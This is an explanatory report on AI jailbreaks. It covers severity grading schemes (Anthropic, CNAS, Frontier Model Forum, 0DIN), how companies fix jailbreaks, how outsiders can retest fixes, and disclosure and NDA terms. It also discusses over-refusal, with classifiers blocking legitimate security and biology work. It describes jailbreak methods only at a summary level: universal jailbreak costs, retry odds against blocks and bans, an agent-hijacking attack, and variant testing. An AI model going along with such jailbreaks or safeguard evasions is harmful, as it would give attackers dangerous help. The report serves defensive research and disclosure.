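### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

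Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate how the comparison changes over time. Log4Shell is a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into much server software, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines somebody jailbreaking a model and getting it to find the flaw, first in that month, when no other tool could, and then today.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Large, because nothing else can find the flaw | 0, because every scanner detects it |
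| Breadth | 0 if the jailbreak finds only this flaw, more if it finds others | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | Depends on the effort and skill needed | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Depends on who has the jailbreak | Not scored |
| Level | Set by the total, and possibly raised | CJS-0 |

The 2021 column also shows why the scale needs room for discretion. A jailbreak that took months to develop, stayed secret and was used to find only Log4Shell would score 0 on breadth and 0 on discoverability. Its total could be modest even though Log4Shell put servers all over the world at risk. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this case, because the result is severe enough to require a response however narrow the jailbreak is.

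Discretion to raise the severity level is less help if a grader gets the capability gain wrong. A capability gain score of zero ends the calculation, and Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the grader may still raise the level afterwards. The rule against lowering a level stops a company from reducing the total to make a finding look harmless, but the company could get the same result by scoring the capability gain as zero.

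By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding deserves a severity grade of zero, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic still trained a classifier to block it, which meant refusing more harmless coding requests. If the grade had existed in June, it might have given Anthropic a clearer argument against the order, but it probably wouldn't have persuaded officials who thought the model itself was the danger.

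### How CNAS would grade the same findings

CNAS, the Washington think tank, had proposed its own scheme on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It would judge each jailbreak on four axes:

- universality: whether it works for one request, for many in one subject or across several subjects;
- depth: whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that an AI agent carries out by itself;
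- unlocks: how dangerous the content is, from material that is already available to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach;
- diffusion: how many people can get or repeat the jailbreak.

CNAS doesn't give scores or a rule for combining its axes, so comparing its scheme with Anthropic's draft takes some judgement. Both consider how widely a jailbreak works and how easily it spreads, though they use different labels. Under "unlocks", CNAS also considers what attackers can already get without the jailbreak. But unlike Anthropic's draft, it doesn't end the assessment when the jailbreak gives them nothing more. CNAS's scheme also covers every subject, while Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks.

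| Finding | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's axes |
|---|---|---|
| A public prompt that works in every subject but produces only what weaker models already give | CJS-0 for its cyber content | Top on universality and diffusion, low on unlocks |
| A private jailbreak that produces working instructions for a biological weapon | No level, because it isn't about cyberattacks | Top on unlocks, low on diffusion |
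| A jailbreak that keeps working while an agent carries out a long attack | Higher only if this adds to the gain or saves the attacker effort | Top on depth |
| A secret jailbreak that finds one new critical flaw in widely used software | A modest total, which graders could raise | High on unlocks, low on universality and diffusion |

The two approaches differ most clearly on the public prompt. Under Anthropic's draft, staff could record it as informational and do nothing more. Someone using CNAS's axes would note that anyone can copy the prompt and that it defeats the model's safeguards in every subject. The weakness is worth fixing even if today's output is harmless, because it may carry over to the company's next, more capable model.

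CNAS's separate axis for depth would also have been useful in the Fable 5 case, because the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke the model much faster in single exchanges than in longer tasks. Under Anthropic's draft, graders have to account for that difference in the capability gain or the ease of weaponisation, and two graders might do so differently.

### What neither scheme counts

A jailbreak that makes a customer service chatbot give a bad answer might let an attacker shut down a company's servers if the same model runs them. Resilient Cyber points out that Anthropic's draft doesn't cover what systems a model can reach or what it may do there without approval. CNAS's depth axis comes closer, but it describes how far the jailbreak works, not what the model can access. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft also wants people to judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised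 access to data, rather than by technique alone.

The developer usually can't judge how serious a jailbreak is for every customer. It could grade the jailbreak of the model itself and leave each business to adjust the grade for its own product. Software companies already do this with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, though in Resilient Cyber's experience most organisations never adjust the score.

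The newsletter also warns against using severity scores to rank repairs. US government agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores for years, even though the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced that approach with a decision process that considers exploitation. Neither jailbreak scheme scores exploitation. If the suspicion about a Chinese-linked group had been correct, any sensible company would have treated Amazon's finding as more urgent, but the finding would have scored much the same under Anthropic's draft because its capability gain would still have been zero.

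### Existing tools or a fixed threshold of harm

The main dispute is whether to judge a jailbreak against what attackers can already do or against a fixed level of harm. The Log4Shell example is the best argument for comparing it with existing tools. If any help in finding a critical flaw counted as severe, a jailbreak that found Log4Shell would get the same grade today as in 2021, even though free scanners now detect the flaw. Staff would then drop more urgent work to fix the jailbreak.

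A fixed rule would also hurt defenders, because a grade could make a company block useful work without hindering attackers. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, because attackers can look for them anyway and software owners need to fix them first. Moussouris makes the same point about Amazon's finding.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that an ability considered advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. The official who set the threshold at Mythos will face this problem when other companies' models reach the same level.

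How much capability a jailbreak adds over existing tools depends on whether other jailbroken models count as existing tools. In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while more than $14,200 of searching found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a researcher then finds a universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that gives attackers the same help they could get from a jailbroken Grok. If the jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, the capability gain is zero and OpenAI can file the report as informational.

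If attackers could get the same help from jailbroken versions of Grok and Gemini, OpenAI would be right that they had gained little from a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. But xAI and Google could say the same about their own models by pointing to each other's. Each company would have graded its own jailbreak correctly, none would have a reason to fix it, and attackers could still use any of the three models. If xAI and Google then fixed theirs, the jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol would become severe even though the model hadn't changed.

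Anthropic's draft refers to "publicly deployed" tools and "widely available" models, which leaves unclear whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts as an existing alternative. It appears to count under the Forum's November framework, which includes another model with fewer safeguards among its examples.

The comparison also gives companies an incentive to delay, because new tools appear every month and a jailbreak that was severe when reported may score zero by the time someone assesses it. A company should therefore record the grade and the tools it used for comparison on the day it confirms the report, and judge its response against that grade.

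Some older scales have no such comparison. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It counts the share of AI companies affected (25% of the score), the share of models affected (15%), how well the jailbreak adapts to other subjects (30%) and how dangerous the results are (30%). A jailbreak with full marks on the last two that works at one company out of five, and on one model out of ten, would score:

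10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 6.65

A jailbreak that worked on every model at every company would score 10 on 0DIN's scale. Under Anthropic's draft, its score could fall as more models gave the same help, because each one would add less. 0DIN's scale is better for identifying weaknesses that the whole industry needs to fix, while Anthropic's is better for estimating how much one company's own repair would help.

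Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk subjects, and cite the shutdown of Fable 5. The shutdown is a poor example because it shows that the government was alarmed, not that the jailbreak was dangerous. Their argument is stronger for biological weapons, where a single correct answer may give an attacker the missing step.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois already combine the two approaches. They set a fixed threshold for catastrophic harm but exclude information that people can easily find elsewhere. A company could similarly give each jailbreak two grades. It would use the gain over existing tools to decide what to fix first, and the harm that the output could cause to decide whether to tell other companies and the authorities. When grading the gain, it shouldn't count a rival's model as an existing tool if that model gives the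 same help only through a jailbreak that the rival could fix.

Someone would still have to choose the tools for the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question for AI risk in general, and the Forum's members haven't settled it since.

### Who should grade

Anthropic rated Amazon's finding about its product as minor while it was losing customers over that finding. Moussouris's agreement suggests that the rating wasn't wrong, but Anthropic chose the weaker models for comparison, ran the tests, and then wrote a scale on which its own results would score zero.

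Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining the scoring system for their own flaws, though it concedes that some do. It would prefer that an established outside body run the scale, ideally OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is developing a score for AI flaws called AIVSS, which had reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author acknowledges a bias as a founding member of that project. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

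CNAS wants the government to decide how serious a reported jailbreak is. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test other companies' models for the same weakness, grade the severity and decide what to make public. The response would depend on the grade, ranging from a simple repair to identity checks or, at worst, a shutdown.

The main advantage of this plan is that it would test the reported jailbreak on other companies' models. Anthropic had to run that comparison itself, and few people believed it in time. The drawback is that the government, like Anthropic, wasn't neutral in June. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and the administration was already in a long dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models. CNAS accepts that a standing process would inform the government's decisions without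 making them.

A second team could repeat the grading from the same evidence, no matter who did it first. If the company and an outside laboratory each scored the four axes before seeing the other's result, any disagreement would at least be about a particular score. In June, by contrast, the two sides were arguing about whether a jailbreak was "narrow" when one of them was worried about the model as a whole.

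### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic's draft has already led to something close to a revision, version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber jailbreaks, which the Frontier Model Forum had released by 9 November 2026. The forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's proposal, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

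The Forum scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four axes. Capability gain and scope make up its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood.

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
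| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can start an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Adding such scores can rank a nearly useless jailbreak above a powerful one. A public, easy and broad jailbreak that adds very little capability would get 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10, while a secret, difficult and narrow one that releases everything the model can do for a single target would get 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should prevent a nearly useless jailbreak from getting the top rating on ease alone, and a powerful one from getting the lowest.

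The Forum is also more careful to point out that a jailbreak rated zero for capability gain isn't necessarily harmless. It wants companies to handle these jailbreaks through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings. This partly addresses the objection that companies would ignore anything rated zero, though companies still decide what their usual policies require.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google worked with Anthropic to draft the framework, but companies haven't yet committed to using it, and many already have their own rating systems. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 until then. Kumari reports that the framework will first be tried on different jailbreaks.

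A reporter can still prepare for this kind of grading by giving the same requests, without any jailbreak, to one or two weaker, freely available models and reporting the results. If those models refuse or fail, she has evidence of a capability gain that the company can't easily dismiss. She should also list the separate tasks the jailbreak unlocked, how many attempts each took, the skill required and everyone who knows about the jailbreak. If the company calls her finding informational, she can ask which existing tool does the same thing.

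## How a jailbreak is fixed, and how to check the fix

In the few cases with published dates, companies took between one day and three weeks to stop a reported attack. Skilled testers can often find a new one within hours. Companies publish little evidence that outsiders have checked their fixes, so researchers who want to know whether a fix worked should expect to test it themselves.

### The available responses

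A company that accepts that a jailbreak is serious can respond in five main ways. From cheapest to most expensive, it can block the accounts using the jailbreak, update a classifier, retrain the model, limit access to verified users or withdraw the model. The order from fastest to slowest is slightly different, because a company can switch a model off in hours but may need months to retrain one.

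Blocking an account takes minutes and doesn't affect other customers. It stops a user the company has already caught, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else, and the blocked user may open another account. Blocking is more effective against people who are still developing a jailbreak, because they usually fail many times first, and each failure gives the company another chance to notice them.

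A classifier update applies to every user at once and can stop variants of the attack as well as the original. Anthropic announced such an update 18 days after it withdrew Claude Fable 5. But the model behind the classifier can still give the harmful answer if a new attack gets past the classifier, so companies combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model while it writes and can stop an answer midway, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

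Retraining teaches the model itself to refuse, which helps when other safeguards fail. It is slow because the company has to check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks, and the improvement may not arrive until the next model. The results are uneven. In OpenAI's tests of known prompt injections through search and other tools, the score for resisting them rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI tried jailbreaks on the model alone, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, so most of that increase presumably came from the protections around the model.

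Under verified access, a company reserves the riskiest abilities for people whose identity and work it has checked, and gives everyone else a stricter version. This keeps out anonymous attackers but not someone who steals a verified account or misuses their own. The public version still needs its own safeguards, as Fable 5 did.

Withdrawing a model stops every attack on it through the company's own service, but also stops all legitimate use there. Attackers can still move to a competitor's model. A company can also withdraw a model for one subject only, as Anthropic does when it passes blocked biology questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model.

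All five responses depend on the company running the model on its own servers. If people have downloaded the model, the company can publish a safer version but can't make anyone use it. Downloadable models are also about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk by Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When fixing the model isn't enough, CNAS suggests that governments help protect the likely targets, for example by better securing systems that attackers could now break into.

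### How a classifier learns from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental support for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, proposed that companies watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly to each one, instead of trying to build a defence that never fails.

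Their most successful method has four steps:

1. Take one jailbreak that worked. Ask a language model to summarise its strategy and write similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The team made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack.
2. Add a collection of harmless requests from ordinary users.
3. Train the classifier to tell the attacks from the harmless requests.
4. Adjust how readily it blocks, so that it refuses harmless requests no more often than before.

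The team tested this on three models with six types of attack. After they trained the classifier on one example of each type, new attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often on average. Altered versions that the classifier hadn't been trained on succeeded 93.6% less often.

Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the team trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original jailbreaks, about 12% of all test attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it used the full set of generated examples. The team also tried a simpler filter that looks for particular patterns of text. It cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but was much less effective against altered ones. A researcher who retests only her original prompt could therefore mistake such a filter for a good fix.

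These results are from November 2024, on models that companies have long since replaced, and they probably show the method at its best. The researchers chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker could study the defence and design attacks to defeat it. Peng and colleagues also suspect that their classifier refused few harmless requests partly because its training and test requests came from the same collection. "Rapid" refers to how few examples the method needs. The experiments didn't measure how long a company would take to notice a jailbreak, test a new classifier and release it.

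The approach suits harms that take many exchanges to cause, because the company has time to react. It is a poor main defence if a single answer could cause a disaster, because the company learns only from attacks that have already worked.

### What a wider block costs

As an example with invented figures, suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000, are harmful requests for help with cyberattacks. After someone reports a jailbreak, the company can choose a narrow block or a wide one.

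| | Narrow block | Wide block |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests it stops | 80% | 95% |
| Harmful requests stopped per day | 800 | 950 |
| Harmful requests that get through per day | 200 | 50 |
| Share of legitimate requests it blocks | 0.1% | 1% |
| Legitimate requests blocked per day | About 10,000 | About 100,000 |

The wide block stops 150 more harmful requests but also about 90,000 more legitimate ones, or 600 for each extra harmful one. Blocking that many legitimate requests would be absurd for a jailbreak that makes the chatbot swear, but it might be reasonable for one that gives people working instructions for a weapon.

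The 1% of legitimate requests that the wide block refuses would come mainly from customers who work on computer security. Suppose 200,000 of the daily requests, including all the harmful ones, concern computer security, and the classifier blocks only requests from this group. The wide block then refuses half of all legitimate security requests, compared with 5% for the narrow one. The overall rate of false refusals is therefore a poor measure of whether security staff can still do their jobs.

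Attackers can also try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs five tries on average to get past the narrow block and 20 to get past the wide one. If the company bans any account after ten blocked requests, the attacker has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer before the ban under the narrow block, compared with 40% under the wide one.

A security professional who has half her requests blocked would reach ten blocks after about 20 requests, and the company would ban her too. A company that uses a wide block should count only clearly harmful requests towards a ban, or have someone review the account before banning it.

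Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak that unlocks only these requests gives an attacker little. Anthropic initially made the margin for biology so wide that Fable 5 refused almost every biology question, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

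Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the block over several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to detail which harmless uses were exempt, and asked experts to comment. They then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it. In August, Anthropic reported that the update had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. It was less exact about safety, saying that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked for ordinary users.

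A company can also reduce false refusals by changing what it allows. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because customers may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. It is unclear how much of the reduction comes from a more accurate classifier.

### Documented fixes, and who checked them

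The table lists the main published cases in which outsiders reported a weakness and the company responded.

| Finding | Time from report to mitigation | Who confirmed the result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | One business day | OpenAI |
| UK AISI: more than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biology safeguards, from May 2025 | Not published | UK AISI judged the whole system much stronger, according to OpenAI |
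| CAISI and UK AISI: several weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Not published | Anthropic |
| UK AISI: universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Not published | Nobody outside OpenAI; UK AISI could not verify the final fix |
| Amazon: cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | About three weeks, mostly with the model offline | CAISI tested the new safeguards, according to Anthropic |
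| UK AISI: universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, before July 2026 | Before release | OpenAI |

The one-day fix is the fastest, but it is a poor guide to how long an ordinary jailbreak takes to fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that CAISI combined two traditional software flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. This combination let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. It worked about half the time. Engineers could presumably stop the attack by correcting the software, without making the model harder to hijack.

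UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards was closer to what a jailbreak reporter would face. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and the institute attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. Some reports led to changes in the product's software, including closing gaps where harmful material could enter or leave the product without any moderation system checking it. Others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to train classifiers further.

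By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak of the full system, and its attempts triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one, but OpenAI had turned off account bans for these tests. It had also given the testers inside information, which let them find weaknesses that an outsider would have struggled to reach. The result is therefore reassuring only if OpenAI's monitoring and bans work properly in normal use.

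*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar experience at Anthropic. The company patched some of the weaknesses that the government testers found, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack and left the same kind of weakness open to other attacks. Anthropic gives no dates for either repair, so readers can't tell how much longer the restructuring took.

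Both governments endorsed this work but published little of their own evidence. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, mentioned "concrete security improvements" at the two companies and referred readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI did the same. Neither body was likely to endorse an account it knew to be false, but an endorsement is much weaker evidence than a published retest with success rates from before and after the fix.

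The GPT-5.5 case comes nearest to an outside check the public could have used. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The fix may have worked, but no outsider had confirmed it.

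For GPT-5.6, OpenAI promises to "reproduce, mitigate and retest" jailbreaks as people report them. It also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

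### How quickly testers find the next jailbreak

Safeguards improved considerably during 2025, though every system UK AISI tested was still vulnerable. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, drew on two years of tests, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold, which matches the figures in Davies's talk, where the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months.

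Jailbreak times varied widely around the averages. Davies reported that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The subject mattered just as much. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, and those for some other harmful content took 10 minutes. Companies had put their effort into a few of the most dangerous subjects. A good result on biology is therefore almost no guide to how the same model handles other subjects, such as harassment.

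More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak either. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (an R² of 0.097), which suggests that companies have to work on safeguards separately from capability.

The attackers have improved too. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. UK AISI later jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours and Claude Fable 5, in single exchanges, within hours.

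These times come from different systems and attacks, so they don't form a single trend. Companies also gave the institute access that criminals don't have. Even so, experts find jailbreaks faster than companies have been shown to fix them. A team that needed six hours for each jailbreak would find 20 in three 40-hour weeks. Later ones would probably take longer, particularly if the company fixed the whole class each time and not just the reported example.

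### How to check a claimed fix

Before she starts testing, the researcher should ask the company for written permission and for confirmation that her account has the same safeguards as an ordinary customer's. Repeating a jailbreak dozens of times looks like an attack and may get her banned. A ban would also ruin the test, because her attempts would then fail whether or not the company had fixed anything.

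1. Repeat the original attack. Use the same prompts, settings and product as in the report, and start a new chat each time. About 60 straight failures rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, and about 300 rule out 1%. Record which model answered, because some services pass a blocked request to a weaker model, and its harmless answer could look like a refusal by the original.
2. Try variants. Reword the attack, apply it to other requests in the same subject and spread it over a longer conversation. If the original fails every time and a simple variant works, the company has probably blocked the example and not the weakness. Send it the variant as a new finding, with its own success rate.
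3. Test other products that use the same model. A company may update its chatbot and overlook its coding tool, phone app or developer platform, and UK AISI found gaps that came from how OpenAI had configured its products. Products that other companies build on the model may have different safeguards again. Get permission from each company first, or ask the developer which products the fix covers.
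4. Repeat the test on later versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* introduced changed models with the same set of safeguards as in July. The same safeguards may perform differently on a changed model, so an earlier pass doesn't carry over. Check the current rules as well. If Fable 5.1 finds a software vulnerability when asked, that is now permitted, but if it writes the code to exploit one, the safeguard has failed.
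5. Measure false refusals. Before sending the report, collect about 100 harmless requests in the same subject and note how many the system refuses. Run them again after the fix. A rise from 4 refusals to 15 is unlikely to be chance, while a rise from 4 to 6 easily could be. Include requests from people who do the work for a living, since they are the likeliest to lose access.

An outsider can't see how often a fix stops real attacks, so she should ask the company for that rate and the rate of false refusals, both before and after the fix. She should also ask when the fix took effect, whether it changed the model or a safeguard around it, and who other than the team that built it has tried to break it.

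## Telling the public and other affected companies

A researcher who has reported a jailbreak can wait for the company to fix it, publish what she found, or tell other developers and governments. Her options depend largely on where she sent the report. Anthropic and OpenAI require everyone in their biology bounties to sign a confidentiality agreement, and neither has announced when the secrecy ends. Someone who emails the same jailbreak to a public mailbox hasn't signed such an agreement, but she may have no promise of legal protection either. If the jailbreak works on several companies' models, she will probably have to tell each company herself, because the systems that could do it for her are either new or closed to outsiders.

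### Waiting, publishing or warning others

Waiting to disclose a vulnerability makes sense while the company is working on a fix and no other company's model has the same weakness. If other companies' models do have it, their users stay exposed while the person who reported it waits for the first company.

Publishing a jailbreak warns customers and puts pressure on a slow company, but it can also give attackers a working method. A researcher could instead publish a summary with the jailbreak's effect, its success rate and the dates of the report and the fix, but no prompts. Much of the dispute over confidentiality is about whether researchers may publish even this much.

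Telling other developers privately lets them start on their own fixes. Telling a government may bring in people who can test several models at once, but the researcher can't control what officials do next. Claude Fable 5 went offline for almost three weeks after Amazon and other companies called US officials about a jailbreak.

### What the closed bounties forbid

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need the company's express consent to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)", the test questions, or details of the classifiers and models. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. It could therefore tell a competitor about a jailbreak, while the person who found it would need Anthropic's consent to do so.

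OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty were shorter and at least as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI (2025) used the same sentence for its first biology bounty. Participants in the permanent programme that began in July 2026 still have to sign an agreement.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Researchers can publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies.

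| Programme | Confidentiality agreement | Publishing after a fix | Telling other affected companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology jailbreaks | Yes | Only with express consent | Doubtful without consent |
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | Yes | The agreement covers all findings | Doubtful without consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No | Yes, at a time agreed with Anthropic | Yes |
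| Anthropic, ordinary security flaws | None in the published policy | Yes, after written confirmation | Yes |

In its security bounty, Anthropic promises that it "will never attempt to restrict" reports to other organisations about similar vulnerabilities. That promise is hard to reconcile with its biology bounty. When a jailbreak works on both Claude and ChatGPT, the text is often the same, so reporting it to OpenAI would disclose a jailbreak of Claude.

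Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure over Fable 5 explains the difference between Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes. But secrecy is also easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, because defenders gain less from seeing the details. That would justify hiding prompts and answers, but it is a weaker reason for stopping a participant from saying, for example, that she found a jailbreak in March and the company blocked it in June.

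### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The argument for secrecy is strongest before a fix, because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, though they want the agreements changed. Secrecy can also be useful after a fix, since variants of the jailbreak may still work, or the same prompt may work on another company's model. But the risk to another company's model is also a reason to tell that company, which the agreements make difficult.

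An agreement with no end date can also hide a slow fix. Suppose a participant reports a jailbreak in January and the company takes nine months to block it. She can't tell anyone in July that it still works, or in November that the fix took nine months. Meanwhile, the company can announce that its safeguards have withstood extensive outside testing. Such agreements may be one reason companies have published so few repair times.

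Nondisclosure agreements may also put off the people companies most want to attract. Commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that OpenAI's agreement silenced participants and left them no recourse if the company rejected their findings. One was interested in the subject but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead, which the agreements are supposed to prevent.

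They propose a narrower agreement that would cover harmful answers and complete prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies at any time.

Anthropic has already made a similar change in Project Glasswing, whose partners use Claude Mythos to look for software flaws. The partners' contracts originally included confidentiality terms, which Anthropic said the partners had asked for at the outset. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that they may now share what they find with other companies, governments, the public and the media. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* explains that JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could then formally warn smaller banks about flaws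 in software they share. Congressman Josh Gottheimer told American Banker that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic had less to lose by letting people discuss these flaws because they are in other companies' software, but the change shows that a company can loosen such terms while a programme is running.

### What a safe harbour covers

Jailbreak testing usually breaks a company's usage policies. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A company could interpret these terms broadly enough to cover ordinary safety research. It could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue her for breach of contract.

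A safe harbour reduces this risk, but usually with conditions. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic won't take legal action over research that follows its rules. Researchers must not exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it, keep any data they collect, or demand payment as a condition of disclosure. The promise has several limits:

- Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith.
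- The company doesn't promise to leave the researcher's account open.
- The promise can't bind prosecutors, or another company whose model she also tested.
- She must not tell the public or a third party about the vulnerability until Anthropic has given her written notice, and the policy sets no deadline for that notice.

Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But read literally, the last condition would let the company keep a researcher quiet by never replying. The EU's Code of Practice avoids this problem for the evaluators it protects by normally limiting the delay to 30 business days.

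The policy excludes jailbreaks, so a researcher who has found one still needs written confirmation that the safe harbour applies to her. She can safely mention a planned publication date in her report, because Anthropic asks reporters to include any publication plans. If she attaches demands to the date, that could look like a threat, and she would lose the protection.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose broader protection as one of three reforms:

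1. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow published rules of engagement, meaning rules about what they may test and how.
2. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbour to people who follow the rules.
3. The industry would build shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it affects.

In Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, companies would commit not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken the rules. This is better for researchers than Anthropic's wording, which requires them to convince the company that they acted in good faith. Longpre and Appel also want people who report vulnerabilities to be able to stay anonymous while discussing the fix with the company, which an ordinary email address doesn't easily allow.

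A broad safe harbour could protect someone who was looking for weapons instructions and claimed to be a researcher when caught. Rules of engagement partly solve this, because a company can check whether the person stopped once the flaw was clear and then reported it. People from Google and Microsoft were among the paper's 34 authors, but that doesn't commit either company to its proposals.

### How long to wait

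Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published the clearest deadline for disclosing AI flaws. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), Transluce says it will generally tell the developer first about a new security vulnerability in a publicly available system, and publish within 60 days of doing so. It will wait longer only by agreement with a developer that is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also tell other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

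Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability includes universal jailbreaks and some other serious safeguard weaknesses, such as those involving cyberattacks or biology. The definition also requires that "a specific technical fix exists" and is feasible. If a company argued that nobody can fix jailbreaks and Transluce agreed, Transluce could treat the jailbreak as a behavioural flaw and might publish without telling the company first.

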